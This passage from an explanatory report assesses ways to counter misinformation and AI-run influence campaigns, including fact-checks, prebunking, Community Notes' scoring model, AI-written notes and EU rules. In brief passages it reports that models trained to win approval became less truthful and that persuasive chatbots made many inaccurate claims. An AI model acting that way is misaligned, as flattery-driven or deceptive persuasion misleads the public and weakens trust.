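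Most people can already tell true news from false to some extent. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so a measure that only adds doubt would worsen their more common mistake, disbelieving true news.

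### Fact-checks and warning labels

A fact-check gives readers a reason to reject a claim and, ideally, something accurate to believe instead. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared five measures in an experiment with 1,004 people, using posts in the style of TikTok, Telegram and X. Participants rated false posts as significantly less accurate when a fact-check accompanied them. Notes in the style of X's Community Notes had a weaker effect. The benefits disappeared when the researchers made the measures give wrong assessments, so errors could undermine automated fact-checking.

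The effect of a correction can last, but it is rarely complete. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the "continued influence effect", in which people keep reasoning from a falsehood after reading a correction. A father in Marrow Bay might accept that the plant passed its tests and still buy bottled water because he once read that it had failed them.

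Fact-checks have also worked outside surveys. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) describes three field studies in which people who received fact-checks through text messages, WhatsApp or a newspaper subscription became less susceptible to false claims. But a subscription helps only people who accept it, and fact-checks on social media often don't reach the people most likely to believe the falsehood.

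A warning label is quicker to read than a fact-check, but it gives readers less reason to change their minds. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a study in which people, regardless of their politics, had more trust in notes that explained the problem than in bare flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers".

Labels marking content as made with AI don't show whether it is true. Readers who treated them as a sign of falsehood would reject accurate pages edited with AI and trust false ones written by people. Labels are most useful when content deceives people about its origin, as with a fake recording of a mayor.

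### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, the most common form is psychological inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and then refutes a weak version of the falsehood.

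The city could prebunk the company's story by warning residents that they may soon hear the plant is making children ill, and showing them the test results, but it would have to guess the story correctly. It could instead teach residents to recognise a technique, such as telling frightening stories about children. That would cover stories nobody has thought of yet, but honest people also tell frightening stories about children when the danger is real.

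Two large reviews disagree about whether inoculation training improves discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos consistently helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation didn't improve participants' ability to tell true from false, but made them more likely to judge any claim false.

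The reviews covered different sets of experiments and measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Results for individual games conflict too. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a retest in India of a popular inoculation game, found no improvement in players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones. The evidence is still too mixed to assume that inoculation reliably improves judgement.

An October 2026 experiment suggests that teaching people about persuasion strategies may help most with unfamiliar stories. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) split 749 participants between a briefing and four alternatives. The briefing covered 13 groups of strategies found in 214,646 fact-checked claims and included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Participants then rated true claims and AI-written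 false ones from 1 to 7.

Overall, the briefing widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims and almost nothing for familiar ones. Belief in true claims didn't change. If the result holds up, such a briefing would be useful in the hours before fact-checkers can respond to a new story.

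The reminder may be essential. Guo and colleagues gave the same lesson to language models that were rating claims. Without the reminder, the lesson cut the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44 points on topics it knew little about, because its ratings of true claims fell and its ratings of false ones didn't. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. The people in the experiment didn't become more cynical with or without the reminder, so the model results show only a possible risk.

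Recognising a technique in a test is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation partway through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was artificial and designed to test that one technique. The effect disappeared when the researchers used real posts or added artificial ones with other kinds of manipulation.

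In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested a similar inoculation video in two advertising campaigns on Twitter. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the pilot campaign, about 0.47 per cent of tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites, both among people assigned to the inoculation video and among those assigned to a control video.

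That result is less discouraging than it looks, because only about 7.5 per cent of the 967,640 targeted users saw a video. Even if everyone who saw one had shared 10 per cent fewer unreliable links as a result, the average for the whole group would have fallen by 0.75 per cent. The effect may also be brief. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's improved ability to recognise the technique faded within 48 hours, so a city would probably have to show the video more than once.

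### Accuracy prompts and media-literacy lessons

An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether something is true before they share it, on the theory that people often share falsehoods they would doubt if they stopped to think. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* considers the evidence convincing, partly because prompts have worked on real platforms. In trials covering about 33 million Facebook users and 76,000 Twitter users, ads reminding people to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation.

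Prompts do worse when researchers measure judgement. The review of 30 experiments found that prompts had no significant effect on people's ability to tell true from false, and the prompt that Guo and colleagues tested made no clear difference either. These findings are compatible with the Facebook trial, because someone who pauses may decide not to forward a doubtful story without having become better at spotting one. Since a prompt works by directing attention, its effect probably fades once people are thinking about something else.

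Media-literacy lessons are meant to teach a lasting skill, such as checking who runs a website. In the same review, they made people more skeptical overall but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without making them more skeptical, so some of their mistakes probably come from lack of effort.

The content of a lesson may matter too. Professional fact-checkers do well partly because they leave a page to look for other sources instead of studying the page for clues. That habit would help a resident of Marrow Bay who checked a story against a trusted newspaper, but it would help much less if the company had invented a chemical that only its own websites mentioned.

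### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes lets X users add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, other contributors rate them, and software selects which notes everyone can see. Twitter started the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta and TikTok have since adopted similar systems, and Meta's system replaced its professional fact-checking program in the United States.

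A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more raters. The system therefore looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind it:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one rater is. The two factors represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product raises the predicted rating when those viewpoints align. The note intercept captures the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoints don't explain.

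The model estimates the factors from past ratings, by finding the values that best predict how people rated, without being given any information about which side each person is on. In practice, the factors line up closely with left and right in American politics.

Suppose a post claims that the Marrow Bay plant is making children ill, and contributors write two notes. One says the mayor's enemies are lying again. The other links to the test results and gives the legal limits. The same 100 people rate both notes. Of these raters, 90 support the mayor (factor +1) and 10 oppose her (factor −1). Assume the overall mean is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous, so their intercepts are zero.

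| | Partisan note | Cross-partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model predicts that supporters will rate the partisan note 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and opponents will rate it 0.4 + 0.1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0, which matches the ratings. It predicts that both groups will rate the cross-partisan note 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.4 to appear, so the cross-partisan note appears, with an intercept of 0.5, and the partisan note does not, with an intercept of 0.1. The two notes would have tied in a vote, and both would have passed Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful".

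The real model is more conservative than this example. It penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes ratings to shared views as far as possible before attributing them to the note itself. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a note's factor must now be between −0.5 and 0.5.

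Agreement across political lines doesn't prove that a note is accurate, and a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

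### Speed, coverage and the effect on sharing

People who see a note on a post are less likely to believe or share it. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by the model were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate test on Twitter during normal use, randomly chosen users who could see notes were 25–34 per cent less likely to like or retweet posts with notes. The researchers worked for Twitter, but random assignment makes the result fairly strong.

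Studies of whole posts have had more mixed results. Miller and colleagues cite one that found a 46 per cent drop in reposts after a note appeared. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* reports that one team found misleading posts spread 61 per cent less on average in one analysis, but found no effect on engagement in another.

Late notes could explain some of this. Between 2021 and January 2025, published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, 900 of them in the first 26 hours. A note that appeared then and cut the remaining reposts by 46 per cent would prevent 46, less than 5 per cent of the total. If the same note appeared after the first 100 reposts, it would prevent 414.

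Most misleading posts don't get even a late note. Of posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55 per cent had one rated helpful, and 8.3 per cent of all proposed notes were published. Some of the unpublished notes didn't deserve publication, but Truong and colleagues also cite a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. In their own simulations, the model left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest, though that figure depends on how they simulated the raters.

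### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose Community Notes. People still rate the notes, and the same model as before selects which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent in the following year.

Most of the AI notes come from the company's own system, the Community Writer. It finds posts that users have questioned, searches for evidence, drafts several notes and discards those that raters would probably reject. It also deletes notes that get poor early ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, but its notes took up only 22 per cent of raters' work. When it and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time.

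Among posts with a published note, 42 per cent had no note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues see this as AI adding to what volunteers do, but the study can't rule out that some volunteers stopped writing because an AI note was already there. People still matter for coverage, as 30 per cent of posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

An outside test gives some reassurance about the quality of AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably, by about 10 percentage points among centrists and by less among people on the right. They considered the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

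Even so, only 13 per cent of the AI notes were published, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, and the difference in how many would have been published was too small to distinguish from chance.

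Both studies measure whether people found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. The Community Writer includes a version of the Grok model trained on notes that contributors liked. Earlier experiments with sales pitches and political messages showed that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful. Raters who check sources reduce that risk, but they are volunteers with limited time. In February 2026, X introduced "Collaborative Notes", another way to involve them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how Grok drafts these notes and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

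### AI dialogues against conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for believing a claim, unlike a fact-check, which gives everyone the same answer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically end up at about 64, with serious doubts but still leaning towards the theory.

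The finding has held up in later experiments. *Just the facts* (1,297 participants) varied features of the conversation, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (955 participants) found that the effect didn't depend on people knowing they were talking to an AI. Such conversations also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and false claims of election fraud (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, *Dialogues on Democracy*). Members of the original team took part in all of these studies, so independent replications would add more than another one from the same group.

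The average effect across all methods of reducing conspiracy beliefs is smaller. According to PsyPost, a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz covering 28,000 people found that it was modest and varied widely between studies. Methods that checked the facts of a specific theory worked best. This supports tailored conversations, but it also suggests that talking someone out of a vaccine myth won't change their mind about government surveillance.

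People don't seem to learn a general skill from conversations with a chatbot, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, so they may need the chatbot's help again with the next false story. People also have to start the conversation, and those who most distrust official sources may be the least willing to.

Chatbots can also use this ability to spread falsehoods. The experiments on political persuasion show that they can move people towards whichever side their operator chooses, and the most persuasive ones made many inaccurate claims. The bottled-water company could offer worried parents a friendly "water safety assistant" that answered every doubt with selected facts about contamination elsewhere. An honest chatbot has the advantage that its evidence holds up when checked, but this only helps if the parents check it. Guo and colleagues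 warn that their list of persuasion strategies could help someone write more convincing falsehoods.

### Campaigns that imitate a majority

Fact-checks, notes and debunking conversations all need a claim to answer, and a consensus faked by AI agents may not contain one. If 300 fake residents of Marrow Bay said they were worried about the water, a note could add the test results to one post, but the other 299 would still make it look as though the whole city was worried. A chatbot could explain the test results to a resident and still be unable to tell her whether the people posting were real.

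Teaching people about persuasion strategies seems more promising, because those strategies already include appeals to what others think. Guo and colleagues found such "social proof" in 20.9 per cent of the false or disputed claims they studied. But in those claims the appeal is in the text, as when a post says everybody knows the water is bad. A swarm doesn't have to say so, because readers see many posts making the same point and draw the conclusion themselves. The researchers' database also contains only claims that somebody could check, so it leaves out most of what such a campaign would publish.

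A general warning about fake majorities could easily make people doubt real complaints too. Suppose 300 real residents and 300 fake accounts express the same worry online. If the city warns that many of the accounts are fake but can't say which, a reader has reason to discount all 600, including neighbours with a genuine complaint. A warning that names the fake accounts avoids this, but someone has to detect them first.

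The city could also correct the impression by surveying residents. A random sample of 400 would show what share were worried, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so people could check whether the apparent consensus was real. The city would have to repeat the survey as opinion changed, and residents would have to trust whoever ran it. The experiments on prebunking, notes and AI dialogues didn't test this approach, so its effect on people surrounded by convincing fake neighbours is unknown.

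Community Notes has a related weakness, because it treats agreement between people who usually disagree as a sign of quality. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a small minority of dishonest raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. X excludes raters whose judgements often conflict with the final result, but this filter failed in the simulations once there were enough dishonest raters.

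Something similar may already have happened without AI. Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy-minded account that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against a note correcting one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. Honest raters may have contributed, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another one. Someone with a swarm of established accounts would not need the public appeals that made these efforts visible to researchers.

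## What rules and institutions stand in the way?

Most US government offices that tracked foreign influence operations have closed or shrunk since the end of 2024. The European Union has fined X and introduced rules on marking AI-made content, but most of its enforcement so far has concerned other problems. AI companies can ban covert operators from their own services, but a ban doesn't affect anyone who runs an open-weight model.

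### The American federal offices

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, lost its funding in December 2024 when Congress did not extend it. According to Lawfare, House Republicans and Elon Musk had accused the center of being a tool of censorship.

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated foreign campaigns and sometimes passed information to platforms. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, as CBS News reported. She said in her order, quoted by Michigan Public, that this would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

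The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps states protect their elections. In early 2025 it put on leave ten regional election advisers and its staff who worked on foreign disinformation, and began reviewing its election work. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reports that CISA said it remained ready to help protect election infrastructure. But the day before the November 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent". In 2024 it had run a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs.

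The Foreign Malign Influence Center coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence campaigns. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other offices would absorb its functions, claiming that the center had politicised intelligence. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* notes that the law doesn't allow the center to close formally until 2028. The Brennan Center reports that spreading these duties across several offices has fragmented the work.

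Some of this work faces a serious free-speech objection. The government has power over the companies that own platforms, so a company may treat an official's "tip" about a post as an order. The person whose post disappears may never learn that the government was involved. In 2020 CISA sent platforms election officials' complaints about posts, including posts by Americans. Two states and several social media users sued over government contacts with platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the contacts caused their posts' removal, so it didn't decide when such contacts become unlawful.

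This argument is much weaker against an office that only informs the public. Just Security, which opposed the cuts, says the Foreign Malign Influence Center never recommended censoring a source. In 2024 the center's openness helped officials quickly debunk a Russian video that appeared to show the destruction of ballots in Pennsylvania. The center also documented Iran's attempts to damage Donald Trump's campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it favoured his opponents. The government could have restricted officials' private contacts with platforms and kept the public warnings.

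Nothing has fully replaced these offices. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reports that states are setting up their own networks. But state officials also have to run elections, and they have no foreign intelligence service. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said that only the FBI can do some of the work (iNFOnews.ca, *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference*). Less than three weeks before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening.

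The government can still detect campaigns, since American officials told The New York Times about the agent campaigns reported in September 2026. But the officials spoke anonymously, and an official notice with technical evidence would have been more useful.

These offices would have been little help in Marrow Bay anyway. They dealt with foreign campaigns, and the bottled-water company could be entirely domestic.

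### Universities and platforms

University researchers can study domestic campaigns as well as foreign ones. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known groups, had lost most of its staff by mid-2024, after lawsuits and an investigation by House Republicans who accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. Stanford denied giving in to pressure and said the group's founding grants were running out. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, began cancelling grants for misinformation research, arguing that such work could be used to restrict protected speech. Other groups, including Clemson's, continue to expose campaigns.

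In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Community Notes replaced them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, later agreed to advise on expanding the notes to other countries, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

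Meta still has staff who look for covert networks. In the last quarter of 2025 they removed an Iranian network of invented political scientists and supporting accounts before it had built a real audience. Meta reported the case in March 2026. It now publishes its integrity reports twice a year, so the public may not learn about a network until months after its removal.

### Researchers' access to platform data

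Outsiders can check a platform's claims only if they can see its data. Twitter ended free access for most researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets eligible researchers ask the largest platforms for public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request certain non-public data to study "systemic risks", according to Slaughter and May. These risks include harm to elections and public debate in the EU, so the law would be of little use for studying a campaign confined to an American city.

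In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the law. According to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data they could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting data independently. The rest concerned X's advertising archive and its sale of blue checkmarks without properly verifying buyers' identities.

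Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that House Republicans published the Commission's decision to fine X and called it a "secret censorship decision". That description is misleading because none of the three violations was a failure to remove posts. The Commission rejected X's first remedies as inadequate and accepted a revised plan in July 2026. Samuel (2026) welcomes the plan in *X's Data Access Remedies* but warns that researchers will benefit only if the changes last.

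In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. These findings are accusations, which the companies can answer before the Commission decides.

### What the EU has enforced

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These platforms must consider manipulation through fake or automated accounts. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

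| Case | Stage | Relevance to influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's handling of election risks | Investigation opened in December 2024 and still open a year later | Direct |
| X's checkmarks, ads and data access | €120 million fine in December 2025 | Outsiders can look for campaigns |
| TikTok's advertising archive | Binding commitments in December 2025 | Outsiders can examine ads and their links |
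| Temu's assessment of illegal products | €200 million fine in the first half of 2026 | Indirect: a general risk assessment isn't enough |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary findings in November 2026 | Could change which posts the feed promotes |
| Meta's handling of scam ads | Preliminary findings in December 2026 | Covers automated fake accounts |

None of these cases has led to a fine for failing to stop a covert influence operation. The most relevant investigation began after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election over suspected Russian interference, much of it on TikTok. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* still listed it as ongoing in December 2025. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identifies children's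 safety, platform design and risk assessments as the Commission's priorities.

The newest case could still help against fake accounts. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to take adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. It suggests that Meta verify its advertisers, which would also make it harder for covert campaigns to buy ads. Meta reports removing over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained. Even so, the ads that got through could have been seen billions of times, as the Commission alleges.

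### The AI Act's marking rules

The DSA applies to platforms, while the EU's AI Act also applies to companies that provide or use AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act adopted in July, gave providers of existing systems four more months to start marking their output.

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
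| Label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Those who use the AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the Commission's guidance treats them as AI systems. If Marrow Bay were in the EU, the bottled-water company would therefore probably have to label the posts of its persona "Dana". The European Commission says text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but a company hiding its involvement could hardly claim this exemption. Even if the labelling rule applied, a company willing to invent sick children would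 be unlikely to follow it.

The duty to mark output is more useful because it falls on the AI provider, which may obey the law even if its customer doesn't. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. Providers that don't sign can comply in other ways, but must show regulators that their methods are adequate.

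Marking will probably miss many of the posts a swarm would write. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. The drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words) for these texts, and the replies in the earlier cost estimate were 100 tokens long. Anthropic's watermark also carries no information about the customer, so it could show that Claude probably helped write a long post by Dana, but not that the same company was behind another account.

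A company that violates the marking rules can be fined €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The amendment allows the EU's AI Office to fine companies under its supervision and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. The final marking deadline passed on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to tell how well enforcement works.

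### What AI companies' bans can achieve

The leading AI companies' usage rules forbid covert influence operations. A company needs neither a court order nor proof that a post was false to close an account that breaks these rules. It can also give platforms the addresses of the websites and fake accounts it has found, which may hurt the operator more than losing access to the chatbot. This sharing matters more now that the FBI, CISA and the State Department have cut the offices that exchanged such information with companies, as Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports.

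A banned operator can open another account, though. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news script used 29 accounts. A ban also doesn't remove what the operator has already published.

Operators can avoid bans by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The GoLaxy papers describe using an open model from DeepSeek, IntelEye's agents were based on a DeepSeek model, and the campaigns in the Times report used Chinese open-weight models. Of the operations that may have reached level 3, only the one that impersonated an Iranian activist is known to have used a model whose provider could cut off its access.

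The developer of an open-weight model can forbid influence operations in its licence, but can't see who breaks the rule or take back a copy. An operator may lose little by switching to such a model, as Olejnik's persona tests suggested. The operator still needs accounts, web hosting and an audience, and other companies can refuse to supply these.

### A shared observatory

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop every campaign. They want to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover.

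One proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form. Platforms would supply limited data in a form that protects users' privacy, and approved researchers would analyse it in a secure setting. An impartial international body could investigate the most serious cases. The observatory would publish verified reports but leave penalties to national regulators.

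The observatory would need governments to launch it and platforms to share their data. The evidence for it is indirect. Tips from OpenAI led Anthropic and Meta to operations they might otherwise have missed. Companies also currently apply the Breakout Scale inconsistently, so a common standard would make their findings easier to compare. But nobody has tested whether an observatory would find campaigns faster than the companies do.

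Free-speech critics would probably object that governments could use the observatory to target opponents. The researchers respond that detection should look for coordinated fake accounts instead of judging which opinions are true. This would reduce the risk, but real activists also coordinate, so a mistaken report could discredit them. This approach might not protect the observatory from political attacks either. Stanford's researchers had no power to remove posts, and they still faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Governments that run influence operations would also have a reason to obstruct an international investigator.

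### Verification that protects privacy

The researchers also want platforms to make it harder to run many accounts, without forcing people to post under their real names. With proof-of-personhood credentials, verified users could still post anonymously. Platforms could also charge a symbolic subscription fee and repeat the check from time to time, in case someone had sold or stolen the account. Governments would have to encourage the use of these credentials, and platforms would have to accept them.

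IntelEye's trouble with unusable accounts suggests that good accounts are already scarce. This gives the idea some support, but it doesn't show that verification would make them scarcer.

A fee alone would do little against a well-funded operator. At $1 per account per month, 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 a month, compared with about $75 for a month of replies from OpenAI's cheapest model. The fees might discourage a small business, but they would be less than 0.1 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's reported monthly budget in 2016. Payment also isn't the same as verification, as X's paid checkmarks show.

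Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge the risks to privacy and to people without identity documents, and add that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may not trust any issuer with their identity, however good the cryptography is.

### Less profit from fake engagement

The third proposal aims to make fake engagement less profitable. Private sellers offer services ranging from extra likes to complete influence campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to deny advertising revenue to content that swarms promote, to discount fake engagement when they rank posts, and to publish independently audited figures on bot traffic. If a platform refused, regulators could have it removed from advertising markets or app stores.

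Suppose a post about Marrow Bay's water has 500 likes, 400 of them from accounts the platform strongly suspects are fake. The platform could rank the post as though it had 100 likes, without deleting it or banning anyone. If the platform wrongly suspected a real resident, that person's like wouldn't count, but they could still post. Discounting suspicious likes is therefore less harmful than banning accounts when detection is unreliable, but it still depends on the platform identifying most of the fake accounts.

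There is good evidence that money drives part of the problem. LKM, the Malaysian platform and the Israel-based commenting network identified by Meta all appeared to be commercial operations. Most of the YouTube channels that repeatedly posted falsehoods in the SIMODS audit seemed to earn advertising revenue. But withholding that revenue would hurt the channels much more than LKM, whose clients apparently paid it directly. A government trying to damage a rival also wouldn't need its campaign to make a profit.

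Fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that help platforms sell ads, which gives platforms a reason to resist. The researchers therefore doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, but they warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes. Removal from app stores would be an especially dangerous penalty because it would cut off millions of genuine users along with the fake ones. The researchers would also apply the safeguards to political parties and officeholders, many of whom benefit from manipulation and would have to vote for the rules.
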